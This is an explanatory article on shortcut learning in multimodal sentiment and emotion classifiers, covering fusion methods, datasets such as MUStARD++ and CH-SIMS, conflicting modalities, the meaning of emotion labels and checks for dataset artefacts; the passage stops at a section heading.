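# Shortcut Learning in Multimodal Classifiers and Their Robustness When Modalities Conflict

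## Classifiers that combine words, voice and face, and what a shortcut is

A multimodal classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input made up of several kinds of data, called modalities. A video clip of a person speaking usually has three: text (a transcript of the words), audio (the voice) and video (the face and body). Researchers often build such classifiers for affect recognition, which means predicting a speaker's sentiment (how positive or negative they are), emotion (a category such as joy or disgust) or a related state such as sarcasm.

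Classifiers use more than one modality because words alone can be unclear. *MOSI* (Zadeh, Zellers and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a reviewer who says that a movie "was different", which could be praise or complaint until the viewer notices a strong frown. Words can also mislead. *MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) quotes a line from the sitcom *Friends*, "Great, now he is waving back". The words look joyful, but the tone is flat, the speaker frowns, and the correct label is disgust.

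In many other clips, the modalities repeat one another. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes redundant information, which two modalities share, from unique information, which only one carries, and synergistic information, which appears only when a model combines them. Redundancy helps when a microphone fails, but it also means a classifier can ignore a modality on most clips without losing accuracy.

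### From a clip to a prediction

A classifier works on numbers, so an encoder first converts each modality into vectors (lists of numbers). The encoder is usually a neural network already trained on other data. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder?*, describe a typical set of encoders. For the transcript they use BERT, a language model that produces one vector per word or word piece. For the voice they use openSMILE, a toolkit that computes 65 acoustic measurements a hundred times per second. For the face they use an image network trained on facial expressions and apply it to five frames per second. They then average each stream down to 50 time steps so all three have the same length.

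Fusion is the step where the model combines its modalities into one prediction. It has many variants, but three basic designs cover most of what follows.

The simplest way to combine modalities is to join their features. The model places the text, audio and video vectors end to end in one long vector, and a single classifier learns to predict the label from it. The classifier can then learn connections between modalities, such as that a phrase means something different in a flat voice. The drawback, according to *UL-DD* (2025), a paper on a dataset of drowsiness recordings, is a larger and noisier input. Designers can also process each modality through several layers before joining the results. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) calls this intermediate form the predominant one in deep learning for emotion recognition.

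Alternatively, each modality can have its own classifier, and a fixed or learned rule combines their predictions by vote, average, weighted average or product. The choice of rule matters most when the predictions differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text classifier gives a clip a 90% probability of being positive, the voice classifier 20% and the face classifier 30%. The plain average is 47%, so the clip is labelled negative. With weights of 0.6 for text and 0.2 each for voice and face, the average is 64% and the label is positive. Multiplying the three probabilities for each label gives 0.054 for positive and 0.056 for negative, which is almost a tie. Because each classifier receives only its own modality, this design may miss relationships between modalities.

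The newest design uses a large language model for fusion. A language model represents text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each encoded as a vector. If an added layer converts image or sound features into vectors of the same size, the model can process them in the same sequence as the words. The survey *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (2025) cites LLaVA, a model that uses a single linear layer to convert the output of an image encoder. In the version that Wang and colleagues study, the sequence always starts with a prompt that lists the available modalities, then has a block of 50 vectors for each modality, then four extra tokens. An output layer turns the final states of those four tokens into a sentiment score. If a modality is absent, 50 copies of a learned placeholder fill its block. Multimodal large language models, which also take images, video or audio as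 tokens, can instead receive the clip itself and answer a question about it in words.

Papers often call joining features "early" fusion and combining predictions "late" fusion, but usage varies. In the survey of language-model designs, early fusion means any method that merges the other modalities before they enter the language model. Wang and Wu (2024), in *Evaluation of data inconsistency for multi-modal sentiment analysis*, list further types, including hybrids of early and late fusion.

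None of these designs guarantees that a classifier uses all of its inputs. A classifier on joined features can learn weights near zero for the audio part, and a weighted average can give text so much weight that the other two predictions never change the result.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a small number of public collections.

- CMU-MOSI contains 2,199 short opinion segments from 93 YouTube videos; five crowd workers rated each segment from −3 (strongly negative) to +3 (strongly positive).
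- CMU-MOSEI, which Zadeh, Liang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Multimodal Language Analysis in the Wild*, is a larger sentiment and emotion collection, with about 22,900 clips in the split that Wang, Xiao and colleagues use.
- *CH-SIMS* contains 2,281 Chinese video segments with an overall label and a separate label for each modality; its successor, CH-SIMS v2.0, has 4,402 clips.
- IEMOCAP, from the University of Southern California's *The Interactive Emotional Dyadic Motion Capture (IEMOCAP) Database*, is about 12 hours of scripted and improvised scenes between pairs of actors.
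- MELD contains about 13,000 utterances from *Friends*, each with one of seven emotion labels (one of them neutral).
- MUStARD++, which Ray, Mishra and colleagues (2022) present in *A Multimodal Corpus for Emotion Recognition in Sarcasm*, contains 1,202 sitcom utterances, half of them sarcastic.
- MER2023, from Lian, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MER 2023*, consists of Chinese film and television clips with emotion labels and pleasantness ratings, and includes a test set with added noise.

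The separate labels in CH-SIMS are unimodal labels, which are judgments of what one modality conveys on its own. Such labels are uncommon; the CMU-MOSI raters, for example, watched the whole clip and gave it one score. Without human unimodal labels, researchers may instead use the predictions of models that receive a single modality.

Single-modality models also give a rough idea of how much each modality contributes. On the CMU-MOSI test clips, those of Wang and colleagues produced scores that correlated with the human ratings at 0.68 for text, 0.18 for audio and 0.09 for video. On IEMOCAP, the same kind of model reached 0.65, 0.49 and 0.63. The figures depend on the encoders as well as the speakers, so a low value does not show that the faces in CMU-MOSI were expressionless. Given these figures, though, it is unsurprising that text is usually the dominant modality in sentiment analysis,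 the one that a trained model mostly follows.

### What a shortcut is

The idea of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines it as a decision rule that works on data like the training set but fails where the intended rule would still work. In the paper's toy example, a small neural network is trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers move the shapes, its performance drops to random guessing because it had learned the positions.

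Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples but does badly on new ones from the same source. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on those new examples too. Developers usually split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so any accidental pattern in the collection appears in both. In the toy example, a model could earn a high score with at least three rules, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Geirhos and colleagues point out that no test on similar data can distinguish between these rules. Telling them apart requires data that differ systematically from the training set, such as pictures with random positions and sizes. The researchers also accept that which rule is the intended one depends on the observer.

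With several modalities, a shortcut can take at least three forms, and a check for one may miss the others.

One form of shortcut is reliance on a single modality. Geirhos and colleagues mention image-captioning networks that produce plausible captions without access to the image. The equivalent in affect recognition is a classifier that follows the transcript whatever the voice and face show. Words are good evidence of sentiment, but the classifier is wrong to ignore the other evidence. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that labels a picture of a cat with elephant-like skin texture as an elephant. Texture is similarly a real property of animals, but only part of what identifies a cat. Joint training often favours one modality even where the others hold usable information.

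A classifier can also depend on an artefact inside a modality, a feature that should play no part in the decision. In the best-known case, a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on each hospital's pneumonia rate. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion*, observe a similar artefact in the sitcom clips of MUStARD++, where recorded laughter tends to follow sarcastic lines. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) uses MUStARD++ alongside a Chinese stand-up comedy corpus in which studio audiences are also audible. A classifier that depends on laughter may draw heavily on the audio, and measuring how much it uses each modality would then give false reassurance.

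The remaining form is a spurious relation between modalities. If cheerful words in a flat voice nearly always signal sarcasm in the training set, a classifier could learn the mismatch as its rule and label a tired person who is sincerely pleased as sarcastic. Neither the words nor the voice alone would have produced this error. There is less direct evidence for this form. In the nearest example from the sarcasm study by Wang and colleagues, sarcastic clips in MUStARD++ almost always have different labels for surface emotion and underlying emotion, and some models exploit the difference. That mismatch is between two labels from human annotators, not between the voice and the words themselves.

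But a mismatch between words and delivery probably can't serve as a general rule for sarcasm. Ray and colleagues sorted the 601 sarcastic clips in MUStARD++ by type. In 178 of them, about 30%, the voice or face conveys the sarcasm. In 333, the viewer needs to know the preceding conversation, and in most of the rest, the text is enough by itself.

### Conflict, missing input, noise and distribution shift

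Four different problems can make a multimodal classifier fail, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

A conflict case is an input whose modalities, judged one at a time, point to different labels. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the recording. In an agreeing case, all modalities point to the correct label. The number of conflict cases depends on how researchers define them. Wang and Wu count a clip as conflicting if the unimodal labels of any two modalities differ by more than 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, which gives 661 of the 4,402 clips in CH-SIMS v2.0. *Words Speak Louder?* uses a narrower rule, counting a clip only if the text clearly points to the wrong overall label and the voice or face clearly points to the right one. This gives 276 conflict cases in the same collection. Clips where the words are right and the voice or face misleads go into a separate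 category.

Missing input means that a modality is absent, e.g. because the camera was off. The classifier then has less evidence, but no contradictory evidence.

Noise degrades a modality without changing what the speaker expressed. The MER2023 challenge has a noisy test set with background sound and blurred video. The organisers' baseline system scored 0.56 on the ordinary test set and 0.41 on the noisy one, using a measure that combines emotion categories and pleasantness ratings. The two sets contain different clips, so noise may not account for the whole gap.

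In *To Fuse or to Drop?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "conflict" more broadly. They call it benign when a cue is missing, weak or ambiguous, and severe when cues contradict or mislead. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. It makes sense to rely on the other modalities when the sound is bad, but when a clear voice contradicts clear words, there is no defective input to discard.

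An apparent conflict between words and face can arise because the video features come from the wrong person. The clips in MELD and MUStARD++ do not identify who is speaking, so Wang and colleagues used the features of the largest face that their software detected with confidence in each frame. If that face belongs to a listener, the video features may contradict the words even though the speaker's face agreed with them. A developer who finds an apparent conflict should probably look at the clip before drawing conclusions about the speaker.

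Distribution shift is a change between training and test data in how inputs and labels are related, or in how often they occur. It is a property of a pair of datasets, not of a single clip. In the X-ray case, the relation changed at the new hospitals. Sarcasm shows how frequency can change. Half the clips in MUStARD++ are sarcastic by design, but the dataset's creators found only 41 sarcastic utterances in 53 episodes of the series *Silicon Valley*.

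### Why average accuracy hides a shortcut

In an invented example, a test set contains 1,000 clips, each with words and a voice, and the task is to decide whether the speaker is positive or negative. In 950 clips, both the words and the voice fit the label. In the other 50, the voice fits the label but the words suggest the opposite one. The example compares three classifiers. The first uses only the words, the second weighs words and voice correctly, and the third uses both but makes some mistakes.

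| Classifier | 950 agreeing cases | 50 conflict cases | All 1,000 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 950 right (100%) | 0 right (0%) | 95% |
| Words and voice, weighed correctly | 950 right (100%) | 50 right (100%) | 100% |
| Words and voice, with errors | 890 right (93.7%) | 45 right (90%) | 93.5% |

Overall accuracy weights each group by its size, so here it is 0.95 times the accuracy on agreeing cases plus 0.05 times the accuracy on conflict cases. Getting every conflict case wrong therefore lowers overall accuracy by only five points. A developer who saw only the last column would think the words-only classifier was good and would prefer it to the third, which gets nine in ten conflict cases right.

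The ranking depends on how common conflict is. If 300 clips in every 1,000 were conflict cases and the accuracy within each group stayed the same, the words-only classifier would fall to 70% and the third classifier would score 92.6%. The problem can be even harder to see in real test sets than in the invented one. In the CMU-MOSEI test set, Wang and colleagues count 1,669 agreeing cases and 20 conflict cases by their narrower rule. A classifier that failed on all 20 would lose 1.2 percentage points of accuracy over those two groups.

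Scoring agreeing and conflict cases separately solves much of this, but it has limits. In the invented set, a classifier that followed only the voice would also score 100% in every column, because the voice is never wrong. To detect that shortcut, the developer would need clips in which the voice is misleading and the words are right. Small groups also give imprecise results. With 45 right out of 50, a 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from roughly 79% to 96%.

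## Deciding what the correct answer is when words, voice and face disagree

Unlike the invented test set, real conflict cases rarely come with labels that nobody disputes. If a speaker says something cheerful in a flat voice, a reasonable person could defend either "positive" or "negative", and a classifier's score depends on which label the test's designer chose. A developer therefore has to decide what the label means before running any conflict test.

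### What a label can mean

A label could record what the speaker feels, which is the right target for a system that looks for distress or fatigue, because a brave smile should not change its answer. Researchers usually obtain such labels by asking the speaker, but *CONFER* (2026), a paper on learning emotion from unreliable labels, warns that subjective perception and experimental conditions affect what people report. Researchers can no longer ask the speakers in most public collections, and in a clip from *Friends* the feeling belongs to a fictional character. The word "feel" is also vague. *Utilizing the Walla Emotion Model to Standardize Terminological Clarity*, a theoretical essay, proposes separate definitions for affective processing, feeling and emotion, because an algorithm can hardly learn to recognise something that people have not defined.

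The correct answer can instead be what the speaker means to convey, which is the target that sarcasm detection needs. This target also suits a voice assistant, or a company that wants to know whether a reviewer recommends its product. Researchers seldom know what a speaker intends unless they have told an actor what to express, and even then the actor may fail to convey it.

Most affect datasets, including CMU-MOSI, record what observers perceive. Such labels are easy to collect, and another team can repeat the labelling. They suit a system that predicts how an audience will interpret a speech. But observers can agree with one another and still be wrong about the speaker, and their answers depend on what they were shown. More than half of the sarcastic clips in MUStARD++ depend on the preceding conversation, which a rater shown only the clip would miss.

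Some researchers use a majority vote instead, as in *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2025), where the vote is over an audio, a visual and a multimodal label. A vote over the modalities alone takes little effort and can help to find clips that deserve a closer look, but it is a weak definition of the correct answer. If the words and voice are neutral and only an eye roll signals sarcasm, the vote is two to one against the correct reading. A vote also ignores how strong each cue is, and splitting video into face and posture could change the result even though the clip is the same. Finally, it favours classifiers that take a vote among their own single-modality predictions, because they imitate how the labels were produced.

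The same clip can have several correct labels. A shop assistant may feel bored, intend to sound friendly, and strike the customer as insincere. MUStARD++ allows for something like this by labelling surface and underlying emotion separately, but most datasets allow only one label per clip.

### What people perceive when face and voice disagree

If the label is what observers perceive, it matters whether they judge conflicting clips consistently. The most direct evidence comes from *UMEME* (Mower Provost, Shangguan and Busso, 2015), a dataset of recordings in which the face expresses one emotion and the voice another. The idea comes from the McGurk effect in speech perception, in which people who hear "ba" while watching lips form "ga" often report hearing "da".

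Twelve actors improvised scenes with a partner, and each scene included a fixed sentence with no emotional content of its own. An actor said "I am going shopping" once to scold a roommate who had eaten the party snacks and once to celebrate a promotion. Each sentence had angry, happy, neutral and sad versions. One actor's recordings were unusable, which left 11 actors, 145 combinations of actor and sentence, and 580 clips.

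The researchers then paired the voice from each version with the face from every other version of the same sentence by the same actor. Four voices with three mismatched faces each make 12 pairings, or 1,740 spliced clips in all. Because people speak at different speeds when angry or sad, the researchers located each speech sound in both recordings and repeated or removed video frames until the lips matched the new voice. Many clips still looked wrong, so a manual check reduced the set to 1,325, and a check by 135 crowd workers reduced it to 990.

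In the main study, 426 crowd workers rated the spliced clips, the originals, and the voices and faces on their own. They chose an emotion and gave scores from 1 to 9 for valence (negative to positive), activation (calm to excited) and dominance (passive to dominant).

Even in the original clips, the raters' majority choice matched the emotion the actor intended only 71% of the time. A classifier that always gave the majority's answer would therefore score 71% on a test that used the actors' intentions as labels. Sadness was the hardest emotion to convey, and 27% of the clips meant as sad looked neutral to most raters.

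The labels given to the spliced clips depended on the emotion as well as the modality. The table shows how often a spliced clip's emotion label matched the one given to its voice or face alone.

| Emotion perceived in one modality alone | Spliced clip rated the same when this was the voice | Spliced clip rated the same when this was the face |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 48% | 40% |
| Happiness | 8% | 76% |
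| Neutral | 50% | 72% |
| Sadness | 33% | 36% |

When face and voice conflicted, raters nearly always went with a happy face and almost never with a happy voice. Happy voices were hard to recognise even on their own. With only the audio, most raters heard happiness in 31% of the recordings that actors meant as happy, and anger in another 20%. With only the video, they saw happiness in 85%. Splicing a voice meant as happy onto an angry face may therefore produce a clip that both looks and sounds angry. Ratings of each modality alone are a safer guide to whether a clip contains a conflict than the emotions the actors intended.

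When one modality was happy and the other angry, the face influenced valence scores more than the voice did. Clips with an angry voice and a happy face scored 2.65 points higher on valence than angry voices alone, but only 0.55 lower than happy faces alone. Clips with a happy voice and an angry face scored 2.18 points below the voice alone and 0.69 above the face alone. For activation, an angry voice had more influence than a neutral or sad face. The voice raised the activation scores of those faces by 1.85 points, whereas the faces lowered the activation score of the voice by 0.64 and 0.79.

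Across all 12 pairings, adding a face to a voice changed perceived valence by an average of 1.3 points, ignoring direction, and adding a voice to a face changed it by 0.5. For activation, the averages were 0.9 and 1.0. Observers relied mainly on the face to judge how positive a speaker was, and about equally on face and voice to judge how excited the speaker was.

Raters disagreed slightly more about mismatched clips than about the originals. The standard deviation of the ratings, averaged over the three scales, was 0.85 for mismatched clips and 0.79 for originals, or about 16% more variance. Raters disagreed almost as much when they judged a voice alone or an unaltered face alone, with a standard deviation of 0.83. These figures understate the disagreement because Mower Provost and colleagues first dropped the least consistent tenth of raters and then the two highest and two lowest scores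 for each clip.

A linear model could also predict the ratings fairly well. Given only the valence scores for the voice alone and the face alone, it explained 77% of the variation in valence among mismatched clips, compared with 85% among the originals. For activation, the figures were 69% and 82%. A model fitted to the original clips predicted ratings of the mismatched clips about as well as one fitted to mismatched clips. People seem to combine the two cues in much the same way, roughly as a weighted sum, whether or not the cues agree. The researchers found no clear emotional counterpart to "da", which would be a third emotion present in neither the voice nor the face.

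So "what observers perceive" is a workable definition of the correct answer when face and voice conflict. It is also the only definition available for a spliced clip, because no speaker felt or intended the combination. Changing the timing of a face, as splicing can, changed its perceived emotion in about a fifth of cases, and in a third of cases for faces that had looked sad, so a spliced clip should not simply be given the labels of its parts.

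### Which modality people follow

UMEME keeps the words neutral, so it can't show what happens when the words convey a conflicting emotion. Lin, Ding and Zhang (2021) tested this with a version of the Stroop task, in which people respond to one feature of a stimulus and try to ignore another that may contradict it. They first checked how well 88 Chinese adults could identify emotions from a face, a tone of voice or word meaning alone. In two further experiments, 78 participants attended to one cue while the others agreed or conflicted with it. One experiment combined tone and word meaning, and the other added faces. Accuracy and reaction time together showed that face and tone were consistently more salient than word meaning.

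The typical sentiment classifier does roughly the reverse, mostly following the transcript. This doesn't prove the classifier wrong, because a Stroop task measures how hard a cue is to ignore, and a distracting cue isn't necessarily a good guide to what someone means. Lin and colleagues also found that nonverbal cues interfered with verbal ones more strongly in women than in men, so the mix of women and men among raters could shift the labels on conflict cases.

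Mower Provost and colleagues review other experiments suggesting that no modality always dominates. When Collignon and colleagues paired moving faces with emotional sounds other than speech, people leaned towards the face, but towards the sound once the researchers added visual noise. The more informative modality can also depend on the speaker. Swerts and colleagues found that observers recognised the emotions of sighted people better when they could see them, and the emotions of blind people better from the voice alone. A fixed rule such as "trust the face" would therefore introduce errors into a benchmark's labels.

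### Labelling each modality separately

Researchers can study these choices in unspliced clips by using the human-annotated unimodal labels in CH-SIMS and its successor, CH-SIMS v2.0. Each label in v2.0 is a score from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Zero is neutral, scores from ±0.2 to ±0.6 are weak, and scores of ±0.8 and ±1 are strong.

With these labels, a developer can identify a conflict without deciding in advance which modality is right. Wang and Wu require two labels to differ by more than 1, which can happen only if one is positive and the other negative. Their rule still misses some contradictions. If the words are labelled 0.4 and the voice −0.6, the two have opposite signs, but the gap is exactly 1, so the clip does not count as a conflict.

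In these labels, words were the least reliable guide to how annotators judged the whole clip, which fits the Stroop results. When the overall label was positive, the text label contradicted it 26% of the time, the face label 17% and the voice label 15%. When it was negative, the figures were 27%, 15% and 14%.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. *EmoMM* (2026), a benchmark for emotion recognition with conflicting or missing inputs, compares single-modality labels with overall labels in two datasets. The voice labels are closest to the overall labels in CH-SIMS v2.0, but the text labels are closest in CMU-MOSI, with an agreement coefficient of 0.80, against 0.73 for the voice and 0.65 for the face. Language and culture might explain the difference, but so might the material, since CMU-MOSI consists of people explaining their opinions to a camera.

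Annotators who give a unimodal label for voice also hear the words in an ordinary recording, so the label partly reflects the text unless the dataset's designers filter the speech or use neutral sentences, as in UMEME. This could be one reason voice labels agree so well with overall labels, and it probably makes conflicts between text and voice look rarer than they are.

### Mild and severe conflicts

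Some conflicts are easy to resolve, such as when the words are neutral but the voice is warm, and most people would readily call the clip positive. Yu and colleagues give this as an example of a benign conflict. Their example of a severe conflict is sarcasm, where the tone reverses the literal meaning. They argue that in severe conflicts, forcing contradictory cues into one representation can do more harm than good, and that a system may do better to choose a single modality's prediction.

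The distinction is useful for building a test, because a collection of mostly mild conflicts is a poor measure of how a classifier handles a real contradiction. But it is harder to apply. Wang and Wu's numerical rule found 661 clips with a large gap between two scores, but that gap was evidently not enough to identify the more severe contradictions in meaning. They looked for those by hand and chose only 173 of the clips for their test set.

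It is less clear that fusion cannot, in principle, resolve severe conflicts. A person recognises the sarcasm in "Great, now he is waving back" by combining the words with the tone and the situation. Someone who relied on the face alone would get the emotion right but miss the joke. UMEME's raters also combined flatly contradictory faces and voices in a fairly regular way. "Severe" may therefore describe the limits of current fusion methods more than the clip itself. If so, benchmark designers should assign the category from human labels rather than a particular model's errors, or the category will shrink whenever models improve.

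People split evenly over the correct answer for some clips. These clips are a separate problem, because no fusion method can recover an answer that the evidence doesn't contain.

### Whether anyone can read emotion from an expression

The argument so far assumes that faces and voices are evidence of emotion. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett of Northeastern University disputes this for faces. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain assembles each emotion, and the way a person shows it, from context and past experience. In the opposing view, basic emotion theory, which is associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, people have evolved a small set of emotions with recognisable expressions.

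In a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Barrett and colleagues examined machine-learning research from both camps. According to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the article, they concluded that the models had merely reproduced the assumptions and examples researchers gave them. If a team labels photographs as "anger" because they show scowls, a network trained on them will label scowls as anger, and its high accuracy will not be evidence about anger. The report also cites studies in Western countries in which people scowled in only 35% of cases when they were angry.

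Barrett and others had made this case in an earlier review, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* summarises. For an expression to reveal an emotion, it should appear reliably when people have that emotion and be specific to it. The link should also hold across cultures and be valid, meaning that independent evidence confirms the person's emotional state. They found that common expressions fall short of these criteria. Trobriand Islanders, for instance, interpreted the supposed face of fear as a sign of intent to attack.

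To be useful to a classifier, an expression must be both reliable (common among people who feel the emotion) and specific (rare among people who don't). Suppose one person in ten is angry, 35% of angry people scowl, and 10% of everyone else scowls too, perhaps from concentration (only the 35% is a real figure). Among 1,000 people, 35 angry people and 90 others would scowl, so a system that reads every scowl as anger would be wrong about 72% of the people who scowl.

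Mistakes like this can have serious consequences. At Melissa Lucio's trial in Texas, a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted eyes showed guilt. She was sentenced to death in 2008. InternetUA reports that Barrett and colleagues' conclusion that expressions can't establish feelings or guilt helped stop her execution in 2022. An appeals court declined to overturn her conviction in 2026.

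Defenders of expression reading can accept much of this. A link can be far from perfect and still carry information, and few of them claim that each emotion has exactly one face. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an essay on the dispute, says the opposing sides spend much of their effort attacking two extremes: that emotion words perfectly match inborn programs, and that expressions are purely social convention. Evidence against a perfect match does not establish that expressions are purely conventional.

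They also have data. Lindquist and colleagues (2022), who review both sides, describe a study of 6 million YouTube videos from 144 countries that used machine learning to classify facial expressions recurring at emotional events such as weddings. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* reports a classifier that sorted videos of faces into five categories better than chance. Ten psychology students who tried the same task did about as well as the classifier on disgust, amusement and neutral faces, but they scored 19% on fear and 17% on sexual desire, no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

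This result supports the defenders, since the faces evidently contained information about the category. It also weakens the case for the usual way of labelling datasets. If the researchers had used the students' judgments as the correct answers, they would have counted many of the classifier's successes on fear as errors.

Attempts to reconcile basic emotion theory with Barrett's theory of constructed emotion have not ended the dispute. In *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023) proposed that basic emotion theory explains emotions as regulatory states of the body, while Barrett's theory explains feelings. Barrett and 15 co-authors replied in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion: More Than a Feeling* (2025).

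### What remains of "correct" in a benchmark

Barrett's objection applies most strongly to benchmarks presented as measuring what people feel. Without independent evidence of the speaker's state, such as a careful self-report or knowledge of what happened to them, a high score shows only that the classifier reproduces someone's interpretation of a face. Adding the voice and the words helps, and Barrett and colleagues recommend including both, along with context, but extra inputs can't correct a label that records an interpretation instead of what the speaker felt.

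A benchmark of perceived emotion is still valid despite the objection, provided that its designers describe it as one. If people in one country read a clip as sarcastic, that is a fact about those people, and a classifier can be right or wrong about it. The designers need to state who the raters were, what question they answered and which parts of the clip they were given. They should also publish the individual ratings. If six out of ten raters call a clip negative, a classifier that gives "negative" a probability of 60% matches the ratings better than one that gives it 99%, but scoring against the majority label would favor the second.

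For some purposes, a developer can avoid naming an emotion at all. FACS, a coding system that Ekman and colleagues devised, divides facial expressions into 44 combinations of muscle movements, and *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* treats inferring an emotion from those movements as a separate step with its own validity problems. A developer could test whether a classifier detects a frown, which observers can verify, without deciding what the frown means.

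The choice of label also determines what counts as a shortcut. UMEME's raters labelled spliced clips happy 76% of the time when the face looked happy. A classifier that follows happy faces and discounts the voice would score well against those ratings, and in that test it would be imitating human perception. But the same classifier would be relying on a shortcut if it were used to find unhappy customers who smile out of politeness.

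## Checking a training set for shortcuts

Once a developer has decided what the label means, they can check whether anything else in the training set predicts it. The easiest check is whether side information, such as the speaker's name or the show, predicts the label. Next, the developer can train models on one modality at a time. If either check reveals a suspicious cue, the developer can remove it, retrain the model and compare the scores.

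Researchers have run all of these checks on the sarcasm dataset MUStARD++. Wang and colleagues went furthest, identifying three possible shortcuts (the speaker, the laughter and the emotion labels) and building a cleaned version, MUStARD++R, without them.

### Side information that predicts the label

Some of these problems come from how researchers collected the clips. Castro, Hazarika and colleagues (2019) introduced MUStARD, the dataset that MUStARD++ extends, in *Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection (An Obviously Perfect Paper)*. To find sarcastic clips, they searched the web for phrases such as "Chandler sarcasm", after a character in *Friends*. For non-sarcastic clips, they took 400 from MELD. They also cut up episodes of *The Big Bang Theory*, and both annotators judged 98% of those 5,884 clips non-sarcastic. The final 690 clips are half sarcastic and half not, but that doesn't ensure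 that both halves have the same mix of sources. If sarcastic clips come mostly from one source, picture quality or the furniture on the set could help a classifier guess the label.

Wang and colleagues tested the link between character and label in MUStARD++ with a chi-square test, which compares the actual counts with those expected if the character made no difference. The statistic was 166.7 (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁷). These values imply a table of 17 characters or groups of characters, for which chance alone would give a statistic of about 16. The association is therefore real, but the p-value doesn't measure how much a classifier could gain from it.

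Counts for individual characters are more informative. *Scale Is All You Need* (Gurjar and Krishnaswamy, 2026) lists the six characters with the most clips in MUStARD++ Balanced, a later variant of the dataset.

| Character | Clips | Sarcastic | Share sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandler | 156 | 118 | 76% |
| Penny | 125 | 71 | 57% |
| House | 137 | 75 | 55% |
| Leonard | 110 | 58 | 53% |
| Howard | 136 | 68 | 50% |
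| Sheldon | 126 | 61 | 48% |

Across these six characters, 57% of the clips are sarcastic. At that rate, Chandler would have about 89 sarcastic clips, but he has 118. The chi-square statistic for this table is about 30, and Chandler accounts for 22 of it. The search for "Chandler sarcasm" may partly explain the excess.

A classifier given only a character's name, which always predicted that character's more common label, would be right on 57.6% of these clips, compared with 57.1% for calling every clip sarcastic. The name is a strong clue for Chandler but nearly useless for the other main characters. Labels for minor characters can be more lopsided. Castro and colleagues deliberately included Dorothy from *The Golden Girls*, who is sarcastic in all her clips, so that others could study speaker bias.

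When Ray and colleagues added the speaker's name to their model with all three modalities and the preceding dialogue, the F1 score rose only from 69.6 to 70.3. (F1 combines precision, the share of clips labelled sarcastic that are sarcastic, with recall, the share of sarcastic clips that the model finds. Here it is averaged over both classes.) The gain may be small because the model had no use for the speaker's identity, or because it could already recognise the speaker from the face and voice. In the second case, deleting the names, as Wang and colleagues did for MUStARD++R, does not remove the cue, because the face and voice still identify the speaker.

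To separate these explanations, a developer can keep all of one speaker's clips out of training and test on them. Gurjar and Krishnaswamy's best model, which used text and audio, had an average F1 of 0.68 when the same speakers could appear in training and test. With the test speaker held out, it scored 0.60 on Chandler, 0.56 on House and 0.52 on Sheldon. Each held-out score comes from a single run on fewer than 160 clips, and some speakers are harder to classify. Sheldon's sarcasm is deadpan, and a model trained and tested only on his lines scored 0.44. Unfamiliar speakers, which other researchers try to correct for during training, probably account for some of the drop, but these results don't show how much.

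### The emotion labels

The strongest association in MUStARD++ is between sarcasm and a mismatch between the labels for surface (explicit) and underlying (implicit) emotion. Wang and colleagues found that these labels differ in 99% of sarcastic clips and 5.3% of non-sarcastic clips. With 100 clips in each class, the counts would be:

| | Emotions differ | Emotions match |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 99 | 1 |
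| Not sarcastic | 5.3 | 94.7 |

The phi coefficient measures association in a two-by-two table, from 0 for none to 1 (or −1) for a perfect relationship. It multiplies the two diagonals, subtracts one product from the other, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

φ = (99 × 94.7 − 1 × 5.3) / √(100 × 100 × 104.3 × 95.7) = 9,370 / 9,991 ≈ 0.94

This matches the published figure. A rule that predicts "sarcastic" whenever the two labels differ would be right about 97% of the time without using the clip.

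The annotation process explains part of this. Ray and colleagues reasoned that a sarcastic line has two emotions, while a sincere line may have only one, and that the implied emotion in sarcasm was unlikely to be "happy" or "neutral". An earlier team had chosen one of those two as the implied emotion for 152 of the 345 sarcastic clips in MUStARD. Ray and colleagues' annotators relabelled the clips and chose neither as the implied emotion for any of them. They also asked for a new category, "ridicule", which became the implied emotion of 226 of the 601 sarcastic clips in MUStARD++. A phi of 0.94 therefore partly reflects how the annotators understood sarcasm, as well as how people speak.

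Wang and colleagues are right to remove these emotion labels from a classifier's inputs, because a new clip won't come with them. But the best published F1 they list for a model that uses emotion labels is 74, far below what simply comparing the two labels would achieve. Such models probably use the labels as extra training targets, so they still have to infer the emotions from the clip. Wang and colleagues suspect this may be harder than detecting sarcasm directly.

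A classifier also need not ignore emotional contrast. Sarcasm is roughly the display of one attitude to convey another, so recognising this in the words, voice and face is using real evidence. The contrast becomes a shortcut if the classifier treats it as sufficient for sarcasm, because a polite smile that hides disappointment also involves two emotions but isn't sarcastic.

### Baselines with one modality, or none

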